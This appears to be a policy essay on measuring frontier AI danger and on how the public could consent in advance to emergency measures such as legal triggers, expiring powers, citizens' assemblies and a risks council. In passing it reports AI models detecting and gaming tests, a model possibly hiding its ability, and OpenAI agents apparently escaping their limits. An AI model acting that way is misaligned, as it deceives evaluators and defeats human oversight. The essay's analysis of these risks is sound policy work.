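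The study scored 12 companies partly on whether they paired an indicator of risk with an indicator of whether safeguards are strong enough once the risk reaches a given level. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a pathogen, attempts to bypass its safeguards must succeed less than 1% of the time. No company came close to this. Eight scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk, because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. None scored above 10% on numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse. Ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside their own models, such as whether criminals were becoming more skilled.

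OpenAI set one of the few numerical thresholds. For AI that improves itself, the threshold was a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is much better than a vague threshold like "meaningful uplift", though an outsider would still need OpenAI's internal records to check it.

Companies can also remove precise thresholds. According to the study, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, the company's Grok 4 model exceeded those for hacking, and the final version left the thresholds out. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. This rule has some logic, since one more dangerous model may add little to the danger, but if every company adopted it, the least careful one would set the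 standard for all.

These scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Many of the scores depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write one of the frameworks. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) suggest a more sympathetic reading: the underlying science is unsettled, and most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models. They describe an established practice in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it measures the risk. Most companies in SaferAI's study had not taken that first step, and none expressed its tolerance as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity.

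Even a clear threshold can give a confusing signal. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the technical document for its newest model, released a day earlier, said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements could be true, since the document was about a single model and the announcement was about where the company's research was heading. But a member of the public trying to find out whether the threshold had been met would have found answers that seemed to contradict each other.

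### The argument over a speed limit

In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed which measurement the industry could use as a common limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed one based largely on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The model predicts text one token, or small piece of text, at a time by giving a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct one, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of about 0.69 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

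Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated goal. Unlike most AI measures, this proposal links a number to a response.

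Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss curve and listing three drawbacks. The first is that pretraining loss misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. The figures, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, combine OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

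| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argued that companies could easily worsen their measured loss without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

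Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If one company's model splits a passage into 100 tokens and another's splits it into 130, the second model's loss per token will be 23% lower even if both predict the passage equally well. Measuring the loss per character of a shared text would largely solve this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily produce such a text. They support the proposed limit as a start, even though they expect companies to keep finding better training methods while it holds and then to advance very quickly if it is lifted.

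Kaplan would still track loss but add three measurements: capability after all training is finished, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check these three. This set is better than loss alone because evading monitoring is much closer to a danger than predicting text is, but it is harder to measure, as the wide range of METR's estimate for the speed-up at Anthropic shows. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These could become useful indicators if other companies published the same figures and someone independent verified them.

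Kaplan's proposal would fit with Dario Amodei's, under which companies would wait a set number of days before using a much stronger new model for AI research. But neither Pachocki nor Kaplan has yet named a value at which every company must stop. In late November, according to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. The public could not have predicted that decision from any published threshold.

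### How a good measure goes bad

A test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, but the plausible range was 6 to 98 hours because METR had too few tasks long enough for the model to fail. By November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A public indicator therefore needs harder tasks prepared in advance, and a period when testers run the old and new versions side by side. Otherwise a jump in the score could come from the new test rather than from more capable models.

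Companies may also learn to satisfy the test without reducing the danger. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers had exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. AI models can also detect tests, even if their developers did not intend them to. Cotra writes that when a model does well on a test of good behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game the test. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example for pretraining loss. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

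Some failures occur because readers mistake a measure of capability for a measure of danger. If a model's hacking score doubles while hospitals and banks fix their software twice as fast, the danger may not have changed. The danger may also grow while the score stays the same, if a company releases an existing model to everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). An indicator of danger should therefore report what the model can do, who can use it, and how well prepared the likely targets are.

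A single number can also look more exact than it is. Epoch gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38, so the digits after the decimal point mean nothing to the public. A deeper problem is that the units may not be equal. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which every degree is the same size. A rise from 130 to 140 on an index may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 140 to 150, so any percentage given for how much progress has sped up depends on the scale. Epoch, for instance, estimates a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024 on its own index, but a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. Both measures show that progress sped up, and that finding is more reliable than either percentage.

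Counts are safer than points on an index because their meaning does not depend on a formula. "The model took over 14 of 60 practice networks" is still a simplification, but readers know what both numbers refer to.

### A specimen indicator

The notice below shows what a public indicator of AI hacking could look like. All of its figures are invented.

| Unaided network takeover | First quarter of 2027 |
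|---|---|
| Measure | The number of 60 practice company networks that the most capable AI model took over within 24 hours, with no human help |
| Result | 14 of 60, compared with 8 of 60 last quarter. A team of professional hackers took over 31 in the same time. |
| Source | Tests by an independent laboratory on the developers' strongest models, including unreleased ones, with safeguards off |
| Uncertainty | The true rate is probably between 14% and 35%. It could be higher if the model hid its ability. |
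| Who can use the model | About 40 approved companies. It is not on general sale. |
| State of defences | About a third of the hospitals surveyed are no better protected than the practice networks. |
| Threshold | 12 or more networks is an alert. The same result from a second laboratory is a confirmed alert. |
| Checker | A second laboratory, with different funders and its own 60 networks, reports within 30 days. |
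| Response | Alert: the developer gives no new customers access for 30 days, and officials tell hospitals, banks and power companies what to fix. Confirmed alert: the measure that lawmakers have chosen in advance. |
| Expiry | The alert ends after 90 days unless new tests renew it. |
| Record | Two alerts so far, of which the second laboratory confirmed one |
| What it leaves out | Whether anybody intends to carry out such an attack, and every danger other than hacking |

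The threshold of 12 comes from a calculation that the laboratory could publish. Suppose officials consider a model tolerable if it can take over 10% of such networks and dangerous if it can take over 30%. The tolerable model would take over 12 or more of the 60 by luck only about 1.5% of the time, while the dangerous one would do so about 97% of the time. If the best model is dangerous in 2% of quarters and tolerable in the rest, there is about a 57% chance that a model that triggers an alert is dangerous. These rates account only for chance variation, not for practice networks that are easier to attack than real ones or a model that deliberately performs badly, so the real chance is less certain than 57% suggests.

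The laboratory would keep the networks secret until the tests were over, then publish them and build new ones for the next quarter. Developers could not train on the current set, and any outsider with access to a released model could rerun the old tests on it. The laboratory would keep a few networks secret and reuse them in later quarters to check whether the new sets were harder. Each quarter's results should appear on a fixed date even when nothing has changed, so that officials cannot time the release of bad news and the public gets used to reading the notice before there is an alert.

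If a developer refused to hand over an unreleased model, the notice would name the company and report "not tested" instead of a result, and the laboratory would estimate a range from the company's released models. Lawmakers would need to decide whether the company should also face a penalty and who could order the measure that follows a confirmed alert.

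## How can consent be given before an emergency?

A confirmed alert does little good unless somebody already has the authority to act on it. Citizens can grant that authority in advance in four main ways. Legislators can write the threshold and the response into a statute, or they can let officials act first under powers that soon expire. A randomly chosen group of citizens can study the danger and recommend what the public should accept. Or voters can leave the decision to officials they trust. These arrangements differ greatly in how much they allow people to learn the reasons for a measure and refuse it.

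### Triggers agreed in advance

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, set out what he called "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take a particular precaution if a model turns out to have a particular capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports his argument that people could make such commitments without agreeing on whether the danger was imminent. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever help a novice make a pathogen loses nothing by promising to withdraw one that does, and someone who expects such a model next year gets a plan. But the sceptic will refuse if the test seems prone to false alarms, so the two sides still have to agree on the test.

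In a paper first circulated in 2025, Zhang and colleagues show how such triggers could fit into China's existing system for disasters. Chinese law divides emergency response into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In the prevention phase, developers would announce which tests they will run, which results count as dangerous and what they will do about each. In the early warning phase, they would run the tests at set intervals. If an emergency began, companies could suspend access to a model, and the owners of computing centres could cut off its computing power. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make such plans compulsory. Their paper is more useful for understanding how a trigger works than how people could consent to one, because Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that would adopt it.

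Two designs in the paper would give the public time to debate. A voluntary Chinese framework from July 2025 has "yellow lines", which give early warning and call for more oversight, and "red lines", which can stop a model's release or further development. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass it. If companies published those estimates, legislators could debate the response before a dangerous model existed.

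Voluntary triggers have a poor record. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Zhang and colleagues counted 20 signatories, eight of which failed to publish a framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, because competitors had made no such promise. A statute would remove that excuse within one country, since every developer there would have to obey it.

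A 1991 American law set a statutory trigger for intervening in failing banks. Regulators must normally close a bank or put it under outside control within 90 days once its equity falls to 2% of its assets. Congress's auditors found in 2011 that the rules had not prevented widespread losses in the financial crisis, partly because a bank's equity often falls only after the bank is in trouble. An AI trigger that depended on reported harm would likewise take effect only after harm had begun.

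In April 2021, Germany's parliament voted by 342 to 250 for an "emergency brake" on COVID-19, with a trigger that anyone could follow. If a district's new cases over the previous seven days exceeded 100 per 100,000 people on three days in a row, a night curfew and other restrictions began two days later. They ended after five working days below 100, and the scheme expired on 30 June. People could look up their district's number every morning, and the constitutional court upheld the main restrictions that November. But parliament acted during the third wave, after a year of experience with the disease, whereas an AI trigger would have to pass before most voters had lived through anything similar.

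The main objection to triggers is that legislators can only write them for dangers they foresee. A law about hacking would do nothing if a model turned out to be dangerous in some other way. An automatic trigger could also impose a harsh measure because of a faulty test. Legislators could allow a minister to suspend the measure, but companies would then lobby the minister. If the minister had to publish reasons within a few days, the public could at least see whether the minister had given in.

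### Emergency powers that expire

Legislators can deal with unforeseen dangers by giving officials broad powers for a very short time. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, designed such a scheme in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) after the attacks of September 2001. It makes each renewal harder than the one before:

| Who must agree | How long the emergency then lasts |
|---|---|
| The executive alone | One or two weeks |
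| More than half of the legislature | Two or three months |
| 60% | Two more months |
| 70% | Two more months |
| 80% | Two months at a time |

Under Ackerman's proposal, a government with 55% of the seats could keep an emergency going for about three months with its own votes. After that it would need opponents to agree, and by the last stage just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committee that oversees the emergency, with full access to the documents. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version of the rising thresholds, in which a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority and can last up to three months, and every later extension needs 60%.

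Expiry dates work badly when the person using the power can renew it. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

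Votes by legislators don't guarantee an end either. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. Before it expired in 2017, parliament put several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. In 2006 the US Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to expire. Another, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in 2020 because Congress could not agree to renew it. None of these laws required a growing majority to extend the powers, so they are evidence of the problem Ackerman wanted to solve but don't test his solution.

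The rising majorities protect consent only if legislators and voters can see the evidence before each vote. A law for AI emergencies could therefore also require the government to publish its evidence, with dangerous details removed, before the first vote. If it missed that deadline, the measure would lapse. The government would have to preserve the full record, including the model, and let two outside evaluators examine it. Within a few months of the measure ending, it would have to publish a finding on whether the danger had been real. The US order of June 2026 against two Claude models lasted eighteen days. Under a two-week limit, officials would have had to make their case to Congress or let the order lapse four days early.

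The main difficulty with this scheme is that an AI danger may outlast the emergency. Ackerman had terrorist attacks in mind, after which the shock passes and the police catch up. A model that can take over a power grid will still be able to do so in six months, and a fifth of the legislature could then force its return to the market. But the escalating votes apply only to emergency powers, and it would take about six and a half months to reach the 80% stage. In that time legislators could hold hearings and pass an ordinary law by a simple majority. If no majority supported such a law, it would be hard to claim that the public still consented.

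The first vote on an emergency measure will probably pass too easily. The US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1 about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Legislators rarely want to be blamed for the next disaster, so most of the scrutiny would come at later stages. A measure that shut computing centres could do lasting damage before then.

### Citizens' assemblies and the stag hunt

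A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to resemble the population. They hear from experts, debate and make recommendations. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister for digital affairs.

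Landemore and Tang ask why the AI race continued even though, in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed within hours that development should slow down. They think the race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, a story told by Rousseau, a party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who expects somebody else to leave will go after a hare.

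Enough trust for two companies to slow down together may be too little for five. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth three times as much to each company as a temporary lead, but is worth nothing if anyone breaks it. A company with one rival should then slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 33% likely to do the same. With four rivals who decide independently, it needs to think each one is at least 76% likely to slow down, because 0.76⁴ is about 0.33.

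Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and governments need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness credible to all sides. Outside evaluators working inside the companies can do some of the verification. But the companies choose these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival company has little reason to trust them and a rival government has even less. An assembly of ordinary people from many countries would have no company or state to protect.

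This works only if the race is a stag hunt. A government that fears China will race needs assurance, but one that wants to stay ahead of China would keep racing even if it knew that China had stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive seems partly to want both assurance and a lead. He recommends coordinating with China on safety while keeping the controls on chip exports, and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. An impartial assembly might also be unable to tell whether a company had kept its word, since its members would rely on the same evaluators as everyone else.

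Ireland has the best-known record of assemblies leading to public consent. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on the country's near-total ban on abortion. Of the members who voted, 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, within time limits. In May 2018, 19 months after the assembly first met, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban, although many politicians had thought the assembly's position went much further than voters would accept. An assembly's support for change was not enough in 2024, when voters rejected two amendments on family and care, with 68% and 74% voting against. Another assembly had recommended changes in both areas, but the government had then altered the wording.

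In France, 150 citizens produced 149 climate proposals between October 2019 and June 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three and the government weakened many others. Some of the proposals became part of a 2021 climate law. In February 2021, the members gave the government's handling of their work an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. If a government can choose which recommendations to follow, the assembly is only advising it on what to impose.

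Assemblies and similar exercises on AI have had less effect. In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen Belgians spent three weekends discussing AI and sent their recommendations to EU leaders, with no obvious effect on any law. Landemore's earlier essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reviews what companies have done. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, which gave less biased answers than the standard model in some areas. But when Anthropic published new principles for Claude in January 2026, it drew on its own staff, its models and some outside experts, and did not consult the public. Meta held online discussions on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people, on questions such as whether chatbots should be open with users about what they are. None of these exercises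 asked people whether they would accept losing a service to avoid a catastrophe.

Landemore knows that assemblies are slow. She proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. If there was time, people would correct the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies would then correct it further. She concedes that the models' own values could distort the summary and that a few companies would control it. People could reasonably doubt a consultation about restricting OpenAI if ChatGPT had run it.

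A citizens' assembly could be more useful before and after an emergency than during one. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set the limits within which officials may act quickly, and later judge whether they acted legitimately. For example, the assembly might decide that no emergency measure may cut off hospitals.

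The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* objects to the emphasis on temporary assemblies and recommends looking instead at the lasting groups through which people act together. This is a serious problem for consent, because an assembly usually disbands after its last session, and nobody has to answer to its members if officials ignore the limits they set. A trade union or a party can keep pressing a government for years.

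### A weekly council of trusted officials

The quickest arrangement, a weekly AI risks council convened by the federal government, requires the least from the public. Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed it in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026). Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what the country should do if it were true.

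Each meeting would produce a classified assessment listing the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the gaps and the steps to take. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly's main evidence is a similar group at her old agency, in which technology companies shared information about cyberattacks with the government and with competitors. She calls that work imperfect but thinks it shows that rivals will cooperate. The group lacked a fixed schedule and someone obliged to decide.

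The council would address a weakness that showed in May and June 2026, when different people at OpenAI saw different signs that its agents were escaping their limits, and nobody combined them in time. If companies had been required to report such signs at a weekly meeting, someone might have combined them.

Easterly compares the situation to the summer of 2001, when American intelligence agencies had many separate signs of a coming attack. That history also shows the limits of her plan. On 6 August 2001 President Bush received a classified briefing headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The briefing put at least some of the signs together for the most senior official in government, but it gave no date or target and prompted little new action. The public first read it in April 2004. When officials ignore a classified warning, outsiders don't know and so can't press them to act.

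The council would inform the government, and the public would depend on the government for information. Citizens could reject a measure based on the council's assessments only by voting out the president later, and they might never learn enough to decide whether they should. The companies under discussion would also help write the assessments, while their critics would have no seat on the council.

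Easterly sees it as an advantage that the council would need no new statute, but without one it would also be easy to abolish. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which her agency supported, brought officials and company experts together to investigate major hacks and publish their findings. In April 2024 it blamed a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email on a series of avoidable mistakes by Microsoft. The board existed under an executive order, not a statute, and in January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members during their inquiry into the hacking of American phone companies. Still, the board showed that such a body can be candid in public, and an AI council could do the same by publishing a short unclassified summary each month, including how many of its members disagreed.

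### The pacing proposals of 2026

None of the main proposals of 2026 fits neatly into one of these four categories. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Every arrangement above would need such tools, since a legislature cannot usefully order a slowdown that nobody can measure or enforce.

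Dario Amodei's November outline is closest to a trigger agreed in advance. It lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and the government could block risky training. The wait is an if-then rule, though someone would still have to define "much stronger". The power to block training would depend more on trust in officials, unless the statute also specified what evidence they must publish.

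In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait its CEO wants the law to require. The shorter wait makes sense if the company fears falling behind rivals, but it also shows how little a voluntary rule may achieve.

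Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed the "Manchester Compact", a set of international principles that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to seek agreement on it during its G20 presidency in 2027, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). If governments accepted shared independent checks, these could supply some of the assurance that Landemore and Tang want. But principles do not authorise anyone to act. Burnham has indicated that they should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), so Britain could face an emergency with the principles agreed but no statute to apply them.

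President Trump has preferred voluntary promises. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that he and six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, saw the terms as amounting to the companies pressing ahead and policing themselves. Voters have no part in such a promise and cannot hold anyone to it.

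### Would pacing laws protect the companies that want them?

The Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", repeating his 2025 charge that Anthropic was shaping the rules to suit itself. In September, he had argued that the companies could slow down voluntarily if they were worried, and that liability for harmful products, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline them, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also said the fear of AI is "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

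The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic leads the industry on several measures and a compulsory industry-wide wait could preserve that lead. When the company suggested a global slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Amodei acknowledges in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the company's support for regulation has drawn this accusation before.

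Some details of the plan suggest that it is not an attempt at regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's position that states should be free to set stricter rules than federal law, and that obeying federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points. A wait that applies only after a company builds a much stronger model also mainly affects the leading companies, though audits and embedded evaluators could burden smaller firms more.

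Amodei also argues that liability is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. Suppose, as a rough example, that a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. Out of self-interest, it would spend no more than that to remove the risk. Liability works well for harms a company can pay for, but it cannot compensate anyone for human extinction.

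Voluntary slowing faces the coordination problem of a stag hunt, as Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause showed. Still, Sacks is right that companies that say they are frightened can do more on their own than they have. The risk of capture by the companies is greatest in a classified council where they have seats, and smallest in an assembly chosen by lot, provided that the companies do not choose its experts.

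### A danger signal with 60 days to act

Suppose an outside laboratory finds that a widely used AI model can shut down regional power grids if someone bypasses its safeguards. Specialists think criminals will manage to do so in about 60 days. The only reliable response is to withdraw the model, which banks, employers and some hospitals depend on. A second laboratory can check the finding within 30 days. The table shows what could happen under each arrangement.

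| Arrangement | When the model goes offline if the danger is real | Time offline if the second laboratory finds nothing | What the public knows at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in law | About day 37 | None | The rule, both test results and the date of withdrawal |
| Expiring powers | Day 1 | About 30 days | Little at first, then the published evidence by day 14 |
| Citizens' assembly, already in place | About day 50 | None | The evidence that the members heard |
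| AI risks council | Any time after the first weekly meeting | Unknown | Whatever officials choose to release |

Under a law with a preset trigger, sales to new customers stop and power companies are warned as soon as the first finding is made. The second laboratory confirms the result on day 30, and the developer then has a week by law to withdraw the model. This gives hospitals about five weeks to prepare. The public has consented through a law it could read, but if that law covers only attacks on office networks, the finding about power grids won't trigger these measures.

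If its emergency powers expire unless renewed, the government orders the withdrawal on day 1, and hospitals have no time to prepare. The government publishes its evidence before the legislature votes on day 14. A simple majority keeps the order in force until about day 74, when any extension needs a 60% majority. By then legislators have the second laboratory's result and know whether the power companies have repaired their systems.

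An assembly would be useless here if officials had yet to recruit it. A standing assembly could hear from the developer and both laboratories over two weekends after day 30 and report by day 40, leaving the legislature about ten days to act. It would be better for its members to decide a year earlier how long hospitals must have to switch systems, and to review the episode afterwards.

The council hears of the finding within a week and can order the second test immediately. If the responsible official is persuaded, the president could act that day under whatever existing powers government lawyers thought applied. Otherwise, the public may never know there was a warning.

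The 60 days are only an estimate. If criminals got round the safeguards on day 20, the model would have gone offline in time under expiring powers, possibly in time under the council, and too late under the trigger or the assembly. A legislature could use a trigger for dangers it can define, let the executive act first for two weeks when delay looks too risky, and have a council look for signals that neither law anticipated. It would have to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, because otherwise a government could always choose the one that required the least evidence.

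If the second laboratory finds nothing, the developer has lost a month of new sales under the trigger, and everyone can read why. Under expiring powers, people have lost a service for a month by mistake, and the legislature can end the order, publish the error and compensate those harmed. Ackerman proposed compensating innocent people detained in an emergency, and the same principle could apply to a clinic that lost its scheduling system. Under the council, officials could quietly restore the model and keep the false alarm classified, so the public could not take it into account when the next warning came.
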